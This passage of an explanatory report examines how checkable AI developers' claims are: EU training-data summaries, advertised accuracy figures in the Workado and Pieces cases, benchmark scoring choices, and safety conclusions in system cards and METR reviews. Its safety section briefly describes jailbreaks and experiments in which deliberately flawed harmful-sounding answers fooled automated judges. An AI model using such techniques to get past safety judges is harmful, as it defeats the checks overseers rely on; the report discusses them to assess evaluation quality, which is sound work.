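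The method also removes questions that don't apply. If a developer says it did not crawl the web, it loses no points for leaving the rest of that section blank. This is fair to Bria, which trained only on licensed data and so had little to fill in. But a developer that had crawled the web and denied it would also lose no points.

### Summaries from the large developers

In March 2026, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that leading companies had still published no summaries. The summaries began to appear shortly before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the obligation to publish them. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 and 30 July. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July, the day the model came out.

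Two of the three researchers behind the January assessment work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which has continued to count published summaries. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026) lists 39, including ones from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. MiniMax was then the only Chinese developer on the list. The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, including ones from Meta, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The lab has graded 64 of the 80.

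| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | MAI Code 1.1 Flash | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

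The lab also lists 46 models that, on its preliminary analysis, need a summary and don't seem to have one. They include Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI did publish a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna. IBM and Writer came first and second in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, yet neither has a summary on the graded list and both have models on the missing list. The lab may have missed some summaries, since it says they are very difficult to find. OpenAI, for example, put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its other material on the models.

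OpenAI's seven-page summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+. Asked for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories" and "region-specific portals". The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and it doesn't give the version. Common Crawl regularly publishes new collections, and a website owner who knew which one was used could check whether it contained a particular page. According to the lab, most developers leave the version out, and none had named the websites it crawled as of 7 August.

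Some answers are so hedged that they cannot be wrong. For the latest date of data collection, OpenAI writes that it collected "some data" no later than 6 August 2026. This would be true even if it had collected one page by that date and everything else afterwards. OpenAI also writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filters and keyword rules. The lab found similar hedges in other companies' summaries, including "some data" in Anthropic's and "may use" in Microsoft's.

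Other claims in OpenAI's document are much more specific. It names the company's crawler, GPTBot, and links to a page listing its IP addresses, so website owners can check whether GPTBot obeys their instructions. It names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as models that produced synthetic data. It also says OpenAI trains on user data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings. A competitor couldn't truthfully publish the last two claims, although an outsider would struggle to confirm either.

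The document covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle" as well as the version released in September. A reader who looks up a later release cannot tell whether OpenAI described that release's data or assumed that nothing important would change. Google uses one summary for a whole family of models, which creates a similar problem. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and the lab found that these often differ in important ways.

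### What readers would need instead

Shen and colleagues argue that laws such as AB 2013 can fail at three points, which they call the specification gap, the enforcement gap and the impact gap.

The specification gap is the gap between a law's purpose and the information it requires. To show this, Shen and colleagues separate descriptions of data from access to it. A description may cover the dataset itself, such as its size and how the developer filtered it, or its supply chain, such as who collected it and under what licence. Access may mean the full dataset, a sample, or a membership query, which checks whether a particular book or web page is in the dataset.

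| What someone wants to know | Least disclosure needed | Do AB 2013 or the EU form require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the training data include any personal information? | Description of the dataset | Yes, AB 2013 |
| Does it include my book? | Membership query | No |
| Does it represent the population fairly? | Large random sample or full dataset | No |
| Did the people who labelled it receive fair pay? | Description of the supply chain | No |

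Novelists gain very little from learning that a dataset contains some copyrighted books, because they want to know whether it contains theirs. Neither law gives them a way to ask. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that Mark Gray, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, urged California lawmakers in December 2025 not to create one. Even if novelists could ask, they would have to trust the company's answer, since only someone with the dataset could verify it.

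Companies must make these disclosures, but enforcement of their accuracy is limited. AB 2013 puts no agency in charge of this, while in the EU the Commission's AI Office has that job. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and the questions covered copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that the office will check only whether a company has filled in the form correctly, not whether a developer used a particular work. Copyright holders have to prove that in court, with the summary as their starting point.

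The impact gap is the gap between accurate disclosure and any change in what companies do. Buyers may not understand the information, and they may have no alternative if every good model has learned from copyrighted news. Companies can also respond by disclosing too much. After the US required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because makers risked less by declaring too much than too little. The phrase "may include personal information" looks like the same strategy. A developer that admits to everything possible cannot be caught leaving something out, but readers cannot tell a real warning from a precaution.

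Orr takes this criticism further and doubts that more detail about the contents of training data would bring accountability. Readers would still not know why a developer chose the data or, for example, how its crawlers decide which pages to visit, a choice that can favour older, well-linked sites in English. Orr therefore wants companies to explain their reasons and working methods. These explanations matter, but they would usually be harder to check than a list of sources. Outsiders can look for a named website in a public archive, but without the company's internal records they can rarely establish why an engineer included it.

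### What a finished model reveals about its data

Even if a developer published a full list of its training data, outsiders who tried to check it by questioning the model would run into several problems.

The most obvious approach is to prompt the model with the start of a text and see whether it continues word for word. If it doesn't, that proves little, as with a search for leaked personal details. If it does, that is still not quite proof, because models can sometimes assemble a passage from fragments of other texts. A match also doesn't identify the source. If a model recites a news article that appeared on forty websites, the tester can't tell which of them the developer copied, or whether the developer paid for a licence.

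A membership test is more sensitive. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word. A tester feeds a passage into the model and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next, then does the same with similar passages that cannot have been in its training data. If the model assigns much higher probabilities to the words in the disputed passage than to those in the others, the disputed passage was probably in its training data.

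The difficulty is finding a fair comparison. Any model can predict famous quotations and standard legal clauses. Passages written after the developer stopped collecting data are certain to be new to the model, but they may also be harder to predict because they concern new events. A tester also needs to know when collection stopped, and a developer that gives a date only for "some data" leaves out one of the few facts that would make the test reliable.

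Authors can get stronger evidence if they prepare before publishing. Shen and colleagues recommend further research on "canaries", which are unique strings that a data owner hides in a text to detect its use. Suppose an author generates 1,000 random strings, publishes one at random on her website and keeps the other 999 secret. Later she measures the probability a model assigns to each string. If the published string wasn't in the training data, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so a first place would be good evidence that her page reached the training data by some route. But a developer might remove odd strings before training, and the method can't help with books already in print.

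Even a reliable test would cover only part of what a summary claims. A list of training data can be wrong in two ways, which researchers measure as precision and recall. Precision is the share of the listed data that the developer used. Recall is the share of the data the developer used that appears on the list. If a developer lists ten datasets but trained on nine of them and three unlisted ones, the list's precision is 90% (nine of ten) and its recall is 75% (nine of twelve).

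An outsider can try to test precision, because the list provides texts to look for in the model. Recall is much harder to test, because the tester has to guess what is missing. Someone who suspects that a developer used a particular collection of pirated books can run membership tests on those books, but no test can establish that nothing else is missing. Yet most readers care about recall. Copyright holders and privacy campaigners worry much more about data that a company used and concealed than about data it listed but never used.

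The current training-data summaries are too vague to test. Nobody can compute the precision of "general-interest content", because a tester wouldn't know which texts to try.

Access to the dataset solves most, but not all, of these problems. Shen and colleagues describe a US court ruling that allowed data owners to inspect a developer's training data. An inspector who searched it for exact sentences from a book would miss paraphrases, translations and copies with typing errors. People have to agree on how close a match must be before they can determine whether a book is in the data.

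### The case for general answers

Companies have real reasons to avoid detail. The best known is trade secrecy. Knowing which data produces a good model is valuable, and xAI argues that AB 2013 hands its competitors "a roadmap". Scale also makes detail difficult. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, and no staff could research the copyright status of each item. Detail could also create a security risk, because someone who knew exactly which websites a developer relied on could plant false or harmful text there.

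Some smaller developers have nevertheless published much better summaries. The lab gives its highest grades, A+ for both transparency and usefulness, to Baguettotron and Monad, two models from the French company Pleias. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend the Apertus summary as an example for other developers. These summaries show that the form is practical, even for a small team.

The summaries for Apertus and SmolLM are weaker evidence against the claim of trade secrecy. Their developers, the Swiss AI Initiative and Hugging Face, promote open AI, so they have less to lose from disclosure than a company that sells access to a secret model. Blankvoort and colleagues also marked most of the web-crawling section, the most sensitive one, as not applicable to these two models. SpeakLeash did have to complete that section for Bielik, and its summary scored only 51% for usefulness there.

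Grades still vary considerably among commercial developers with more to protect. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 summary earned a B for transparency, and Adobe's summary for its Firefly image generator earned a B+ for usefulness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have never scored above D+ for usefulness. If companies needed secrecy to compete, their grades would probably be more uniform.

The companies' arguments are also much stronger for some details than for others. Disclosing the exact mixture of sources and the rules for filtering them could well help a competitor, but naming the version of Common Crawl is unlikely to, because anyone can download every version. Scale is a good reason for not checking the rights to every image, but a crawler already records the address of each page it visits, so a program could list the domains with the most pages. As for security, an attacker can already guess that developers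 collect text from the best-known websites, and AB 2013 exempts systems built solely for security.

Fear of lawsuits explains the pattern better than any of these reasons. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer that fully complies with AB 2013 may give evidence to people who want to sue it for copyright or privacy violations, which carry far higher penalties than a vague summary does. The Law Society of Ireland raises the same problem with the EU form. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summaries about which domains the company had scraped. Bria, which trains only on licensed data, has much less to fear from an accurate answer, and both of its graded summaries earned an A+ for usefulness on the lab's current list.

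## Accuracy figures and benchmark scores

A bare "98% accurate" fails four of the five parts of the test for a checkable claim because it gives only a value. It still seems more testable than boilerplate, since a percentage is specific and few competitors could truthfully copy it.

### Workado's 98 percent

Until June 2024, the Arizona company Workado (then named Content at Scale AI) advertised that its program could identify "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or an AI had written a text. The advertisements mentioned ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and claimed that the program had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. Marketers, students and other writers could try it for free.

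The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, investigated and said in its *Complaint* that Workado had neither built nor tested the model. The company was using a free model from Hugging Face that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

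*Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* lists the model's 98.2% accuracy under "in-domain" performance, meaning performance on the kind of text it was trained on. The students, Sivesind and Winje, also tested the model on other kinds of text and posted the results online, where the FTC found them.

| Text in the test | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
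| Academic, by people and AI | Share of all texts classified correctly | 98.3% |
| Non-academic, by people and AI | Share of all texts classified correctly | 74.5% at best |
| Non-academic, by AI only | Share recognised as AI-written | 53.2% |

So the advertised figure was a real result, but for a population of texts that few of Workado's customers had any reason to submit.

The FTC also described the figures imprecisely when it announced the case in April 2025. It wrote that independent testing had found an accuracy rate of "just 53 percent" on general-purpose content, and a senior official compared the product to a coin toss. But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, and its best overall accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%. A coin toss would wrongly flag half of the human-written texts, whereas the model correctly cleared about 96% of them, if both of the students'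 figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. The people who ran the tests had built the model, so the testing was independent only of Workado.

None of this supports the advertised 98%, because 74.5% is still far below it. But it shows how easily one percentage can be substituted for another, even in a document that criticises a company for doing so.

### The evidence an advertiser must hold

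Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC charged that Workado's accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked adequate evidence for it when it made the claim. The agency therefore did not have to establish the program's true accuracy, and an advertiser that guesses a figure and happens to be right can still break the law.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025 and runs for 20 years, allows the company to make claims about how well a product detects AI content only if they are not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Such evidence means tests, research or other expert work that qualified people have carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods generally accepted in their profession as accurate. There must be enough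 evidence, and it must be good and recent enough, to support the particular claim.

Because the evidence must be objective and produced by accepted methods, Workado can't rely on a demonstration that its sales team put together. The evidence must also be relevant to the claim, so even a sound study of research abstracts can't support a claim about marketing copy. It must be recent because a detector that recognises text from one year's chatbots may miss text from the next year's. Workado must have adequate evidence each time it repeats a claim.

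The order also requires Workado to keep records of much the same details that the advertisement left out. These records include the test data and its sources, the steps taken to prevent overlap between training and test data, the reasons for thinking the test data suits the product's expected uses, and any tables that count each kind of right and wrong answer. Workado must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims.

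Workado also had to email its subscribers about the settlement and must file yearly compliance reports with the FTC. It paid nothing, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), but each future violation could cost it up to $53,088.

The FTC can check Workado's future accuracy claims by demanding the records, but customers may not be able to. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement that Workado post a statement of the supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The order contains no such requirement, although its definitions still refer to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence", so the drafters probably removed the provision and missed the reference. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center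 and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing, and the second also wanted Workado to publish its tools' efficacy online. The FTC declined, replying that the order already gave consumers substantial protection.

The standard also depends on a profession having settled methods. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring think the rules for what counts as good evidence of AI performance are still developing, and that companies will probably need information about both training and testing.

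### One severe hallucination in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. In these summaries, a hallucination is a statement that the AI made up or got wrong, such as a mention of a drug the patient never took. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<.001%" and "<1 per 100,000", which are the same rate.

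This claim gives a value but doesn't define what it measures. Pieces had developed its own severity scale, and readers of the advertisement could not tell whether a wrong dose, for example, counted as severe. They also could not tell whether the company counted errors per summary or per sentence, which can change the figure a great deal. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those significant, or about one sentence in 155. If these significant errors fell at random, 12% of 20-sentence summaries would contain at least one. The notes came from other systems, so the study doesn't contradict Pieces, but a company with those results could advertise an error rate of either 0.65% per sentence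 or 12% per summary.

When Pieces Technologies (2023) announced its millionth summary in August, its press release gave a "hallucination rate of <.001" at the top and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% in the text. As a fraction, .001 is 0.1%, so the two numbers agree, although the first covers all hallucinations and the second only severe ones. The rate it later advertised, .001%, is a hundred times lower. The software may have improved that much, since the company also said that its error rate was falling rapidly, or the company may have added a percent sign to the same digits. The published figures don't show which happened.

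The Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces and concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate". The two sides reached a settlement in September 2024, described in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces paid no penalty. For five years, whenever it advertises a metric or benchmark for its generative AI, it must either clearly disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and harmful uses of its products.

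Pieces denies any wrongdoing. In a statement to the HIPAA Journal, published in *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company said that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. It also pointed out that the industry had no common way of classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity. The lack of a common standard is a fair defence against the charge of using the wrong definition, but it is also the best reason to publish the definition, since readers can't otherwise tell which one was used.

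The settlement does not establish the true rate. Of the two ways to comply, providing a definition and a method would mean a hospital could try to repeat the measurement on its own summaries, while with an auditor's report it would have to trust the auditor. Dallas Innovates' *Dallas' Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches 'SmarterNotes' Clinical AI Solution* reports that another company has since bought Pieces and used its technology in a new product.

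### How many summaries the claim needs

Even with a perfect definition of "severe", a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes a great deal of evidence. Suppose that the true rate is p and that reviewers check n summaries chosen at random. The chance that they find no severe error is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance at 5%:

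(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, known as the rule of three. To bring it down to 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. If they found one, they would need to check about 474,000, and if they found two, about 630,000.

| Summaries reviewed with no severe error | 95% upper bound on the rate |
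|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The first row matches a real trial, reported in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Doctors gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-drafted hospital summaries and judged none of them likely to cause severe harm. That is encouraging but compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, 3,000 times the rate Pieces advertised.

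Pieces had certainly produced enough summaries. It passed one million in August 2023, and Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* gives a total of more than 5.4 million by the time of the settlement. But the relevant number is how many of them someone had checked against the patient's record. At five minutes each, 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one clinician. A company could instead count the errors that doctors report during ordinary use, but that count would leave out any errors the doctors didn't notice. If reviewers catch only half of the severe errors, the requirement doubles to 600,000 checks.

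The formula also assumes that errors occur independently. The first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each, and a mistake in one summary may well reappear in that patient's next one. In the extreme case, where each patient's summaries are either all correct or all wrong, reviewing the whole million without finding an error would count as only 72,000 observations, and the upper bound would be about 1 in 24,000.

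Refuting the claim would take much less work than proving it. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a hospital that checked 3,000 random summaries would have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe error. At the advertised rate, that chance would be at most about 3%. A single hospital could therefore gather strong evidence against the figure in a few weeks, provided that Pieces had told it what "severe" meant.

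### Enforcement in 2026

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" at the FTC, which has cut back on cases about the actual capabilities of AI products but still brings cases against companies that make false claims about them. The accuracy of a company's statements therefore matters more, since the FTC is less likely to object to a weak product if its seller describes it honestly.

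The FTC settled one such case this year with Air AI, a startup that sold business opportunities to entrepreneurs. The agency had accused it mainly of false promises about earnings and refunds, but also of misrepresenting the performance and efficacy of what it sold. The settlement bans the company and its owners from marketing business opportunities. It includes an $18 million judgment, but they will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest, according to CFO Dive. Even a successful case may therefore recover little for customers.

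In July the FTC turned to a different kind of accuracy. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's output away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. The company may be able to avoid deceiving them by truthfully describing the model's aims. If the FTC adopts the statement, developers will have a new reason to publish such descriptions. But an aim is harder to test than an error rate, because outsiders can observe a model's answers without learning what its developer intended.

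### What a benchmark score leaves out

Developers of large models usually publish benchmark scores rather than a single accuracy figure. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Benchmark scores should be easier to check, because anyone with the questions and the model can run the test. But a score also depends on several choices that aren't visible in the headline figure.

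A benchmark score depends partly on how the answers are marked. *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, by Singh (2026), includes a small experiment with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To mark each problem, a program must first find the final answer in the model's written working. Singh changed only the rule for finding that answer, and the model's score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% although its output was the same. The experiment covered one model on one test, and Singh calls it exploratory. Still, an outsider who reran a developer's test with a different rule could wrongly conclude that the developer had greatly overstated or understated the score.

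The number of attempts matters just as much. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one try. If the developer allows five independent tries and counts a problem as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 83% rather than 30%. Both figures would be true, but the higher one is relevant to a user who can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a piece of code, and misleading for a user who can't.

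Some test questions may also have been in the training data. If a fifth of them were, and the model answers 95% of those correctly but only 60% of the others, it will score 67% instead of 60%. Rerunning the test would give the same 67%, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. The tester would need new questions or a reliable account of the training data, and the published summaries don't provide such an account.

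The model may also have changed. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps mostly unpublished. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on it. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI ran the test itself and got about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, or used an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the 290 Epoch AI used. The released model was also a different version from the one announced in December, which OpenAI never released, so outsiders can't check the 25% score. The question now has little practical importance because newer models have passed both scores.

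Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a similar problem in April 2025 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A version that Meta labelled "experimental" ranked second, and Meta publicised the result. The version that Meta had released for download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta's claim was accurate for anyone who read the label, but nobody could download the version that ranked second. LMArena later tightened its rules.

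In both cases, a later test gave a much worse result. This shows that the published score was a poor guide to what users would get, though it does not prove the score false.

### False claims and unsupported ones

Singh mainly examines the seemingly simple claim that two models perform equally well. Developers often compress a model by storing its internal numbers less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They then tell users that the compressed model shows "negligible" loss or matches the original, usually because the two score nearly the same on a benchmark.

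Two models with similar scores can get many different questions right. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model each attempted 1,000 GSM8K problems and scored 74.28% and 73.70% on average over five runs. But 9.12% of the answers were right in the first version and wrong in the second, and 8.54% were the reverse. The versions differed on more than one problem in six, but their scores were close because the differences almost cancelled out. Singh also examined 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were exactly equal in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

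To support a claim of equality, a developer first has to choose a margin, which is the largest difference that it considers unimportant. The number of test questions needed then depends on the margin, m, and on the share of questions where one model is right and the other wrong, d. For a standard statistical test with an 80% chance of confirming two models that really are equal, the formula is approximately:

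n = 6.18 × d / m²

In the GSM8K example, d is 0.1766, so a margin of two percentage points requires about 2,730 questions, nearly three times as many as the experiment used. Halving the margin would quadruple the number. For a given margin, the number depends on how often the two models disagree, so a hard benchmark doesn't necessarily need more questions than an easy one.

Singh used this standard to audit 17 published claims that compressed models match their originals. The claims came from research papers, official model cards and software vendors' documentation. One turned out not to meet the audit's entry rules, which left 16.

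| What Singh looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| A margin stated in advance | 0 of 16 |
| Answer-by-answer results for the tests behind the claim | 0 of 16 |
| Enough information to assess the size of the evaluation | 11 of 16 |
| A large enough evaluation for a two-point margin | 10 of those 11 |

Ten of the 16 sources made the claim only in words, such as "practically no accuracy decrease". The other six gave numbers, but these were results, not margins chosen beforehand. Singh could not assess five claims. Some lacked a sample size or a baseline score, and for some the main evidence was only a chart with no readable figures.

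The audit called none of the claims false, and Singh thinks several are very probably correct. A compressed model may match its original perfectly even if its developer tested it on too few questions. A claim is unsupported when it goes further than the evidence offered for it, and a reader who can't rerun the comparison often can't tell whether it is also false. The FTC's rule for advertisers covers both false and unsupported claims, so the agency could act against Workado without first measuring how well the detector worked.

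The results are milder than the two zeros in the table suggest. All but one of the evaluations that Singh could assess were large enough. The exception, in a well-known paper on the compression method GPTQ, used 1,838 questions when an estimated 2,010 were needed. Even this shortfall is uncertain, because none of the sources reported how often the models disagreed and Singh had to estimate the rate from other comparisons. The count of undersized evaluations also went from one to five, then to four and back to one, as Singh revised how to apply the audit's rules. Singh reports every revision and publishes the underlying data, so readers can check the final count.

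The more serious finding is that answer-by-answer results are missing, because outsiders can't make up for their absence. Anyone who doubts that an evaluation was large enough can run a bigger one if the models are available, but they can't check the original comparison without knowing which questions each model got right. Singh estimates that a file of these results would be only a few megabytes for a typical benchmark. It would contain no training data or trade secrets about how the developer built the model, so the usual reasons for withholding information hardly apply. A benchmark's owner may have a better reason if the file would reveal unpublished questions, but the developer could then release the question numbers and marks without the text.

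## Safety conclusions in system cards and risk reports

After testing a model, a developer decides whether it is safe enough to release and explains that decision in the system card. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the danger of a catastrophe from its current models is low. These conclusions matter more than any single test score, but outsiders can usually check much less of the reasoning behind them.

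### From test to release

In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for two models, Claude Mythos 5 and the generally available Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for automated AI research because a model that could do this work without people might lead to stronger models being developed faster than anyone could make them safe. In the card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was still "well below the capability level of our human engineers" and said that outside testing by METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, was consistent with this.

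METR's testing is the easiest part of the evidence to trace, because METR published its own account.

| Step | What the public can see | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test | METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks | Not without METR's tasks |
| Score | Mythos 5 generally beat an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR gives no figures | No |
| Threshold | A description in words | Outsiders can read it but can't measure the model against it |
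| Judgement | "Well below" human engineers | No, though critics can dispute it |
| Release | Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available | Anyone could confirm this |

METR (2026) had hoped that the 38 tasks would quickly give an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, but they were not hard enough. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. It also misread some detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

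As Anthropic said, METR's results were consistent with the company's conclusion. But METR's test did not find the model's limit, so the results were also consistent with many other conclusions, including some that are much more worrying.

The threshold is even harder for outsiders to apply. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic considered whether the model was close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and whether AI had caused a "dramatic" acceleration of research. Answering the second question requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic's research would have gone without AI, and only the company has the records needed to make one.

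METR later saw some of those records. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This doesn't prove the June conclusion wrong, partly because Anthropic revised the threshold sometime before its August report.

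Anthropic also made a firmer statement in its public report than in the private version METR saw. According to the commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. With any realistic margin of error, an estimate of 1.97 can't establish whether the true factor is above or below two.

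A short summary can also make outside evidence seem stronger than it is. In the September card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic again cited "external testing" by METR. According to METR (2026), this was a preliminary assessment that relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, with ten business days of access to the model. METR's explanation appears in the card but not in the summary.

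By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability, and that the company strengthened its protections as a result. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Someone with suitable access could confirm that Astra met the threshold by watching it break into test copies of such systems. But the case for releasing Astra depends on the protections being adequate, which no single demonstration could prove.

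### Five kinds of safety claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims into five kinds and list the evidence that each needs.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging method, scoring rules, model version | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the pass mark |
| Effect of alignment training | Training on human feedback cut toxic output by 80% | Training settings, reward model, tests, original model | Reward model and tests |
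| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no added weapons risk above the threshold | Test protocol, threshold and reasons for it, scope of the tests | Protocol and reasons for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts | Jailbreaks, principles used in training, scoring rules, model version | Jailbreaks and scoring rules |
| Overall risk | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | Detailed method and independent access |

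A reward model is a program that scores a model's answers during training. Red-teamers try to make a model cause harm, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past its safeguards.

The judging method matters because a judge can be fooled. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by Panfilov and others in which models answered harmful requests with text that sounded dangerous but contained deliberate errors. These answers fooled every automated judge that looked only at the output. Counting them as successful attacks would make the model look less safe than it was.

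Some cases don't fit the list exactly. The first row's example comes from HarmBench, whose prompts are public, so the complaint about missing prompts applies mainly to companies' in-house tests. Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5 combines two of the listed kinds, because Anthropic used a red-team summary to support a claim about overall risk.

### The evidential inversion

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in most of machine learning, researchers have to disclose more when a result matters more, but that in AI safety the relationship is often reversed. They call this the "evidential inversion".

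| Claim | Consequence | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test | Low to moderate | High |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Moderate | Moderate |
| Pass rate on a safety test | High | Low |
| Red-team summary about weapons | Very high | Minimal |
| Conclusion about systemic risk | Shapes government policy | Near zero |

The ratings in this position paper are judgements that draw on published transparency scores. The paper does not explain how it measured consequence, and other researchers might have chosen five different rows.

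The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index provides a rough test of the thesis. As the thesis predicts, far fewer companies published risk evaluations (four) than capability evaluations (twelve). But the evaluations were reproducible for one of the four companies and two of the twelve, so the reproducible share was no lower for risk, though these numbers are too small to settle the matter. No company's tests of its safeguards were reproducible, which fits the thesis.

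Part of the pattern would remain even if companies withheld nothing. An MMLU score is a single result, but a conclusion about systemic risk combines dozens of results with assumptions about attackers, safeguards and future use. Rerunning the tests would not check those assumptions. Vishwarupe and colleagues mostly attribute the pattern to missing material, which seems right for the middle rows of their table. For the bottom row, publishing everything would let critics see where they disagree, but it would not make the conclusion reproducible.

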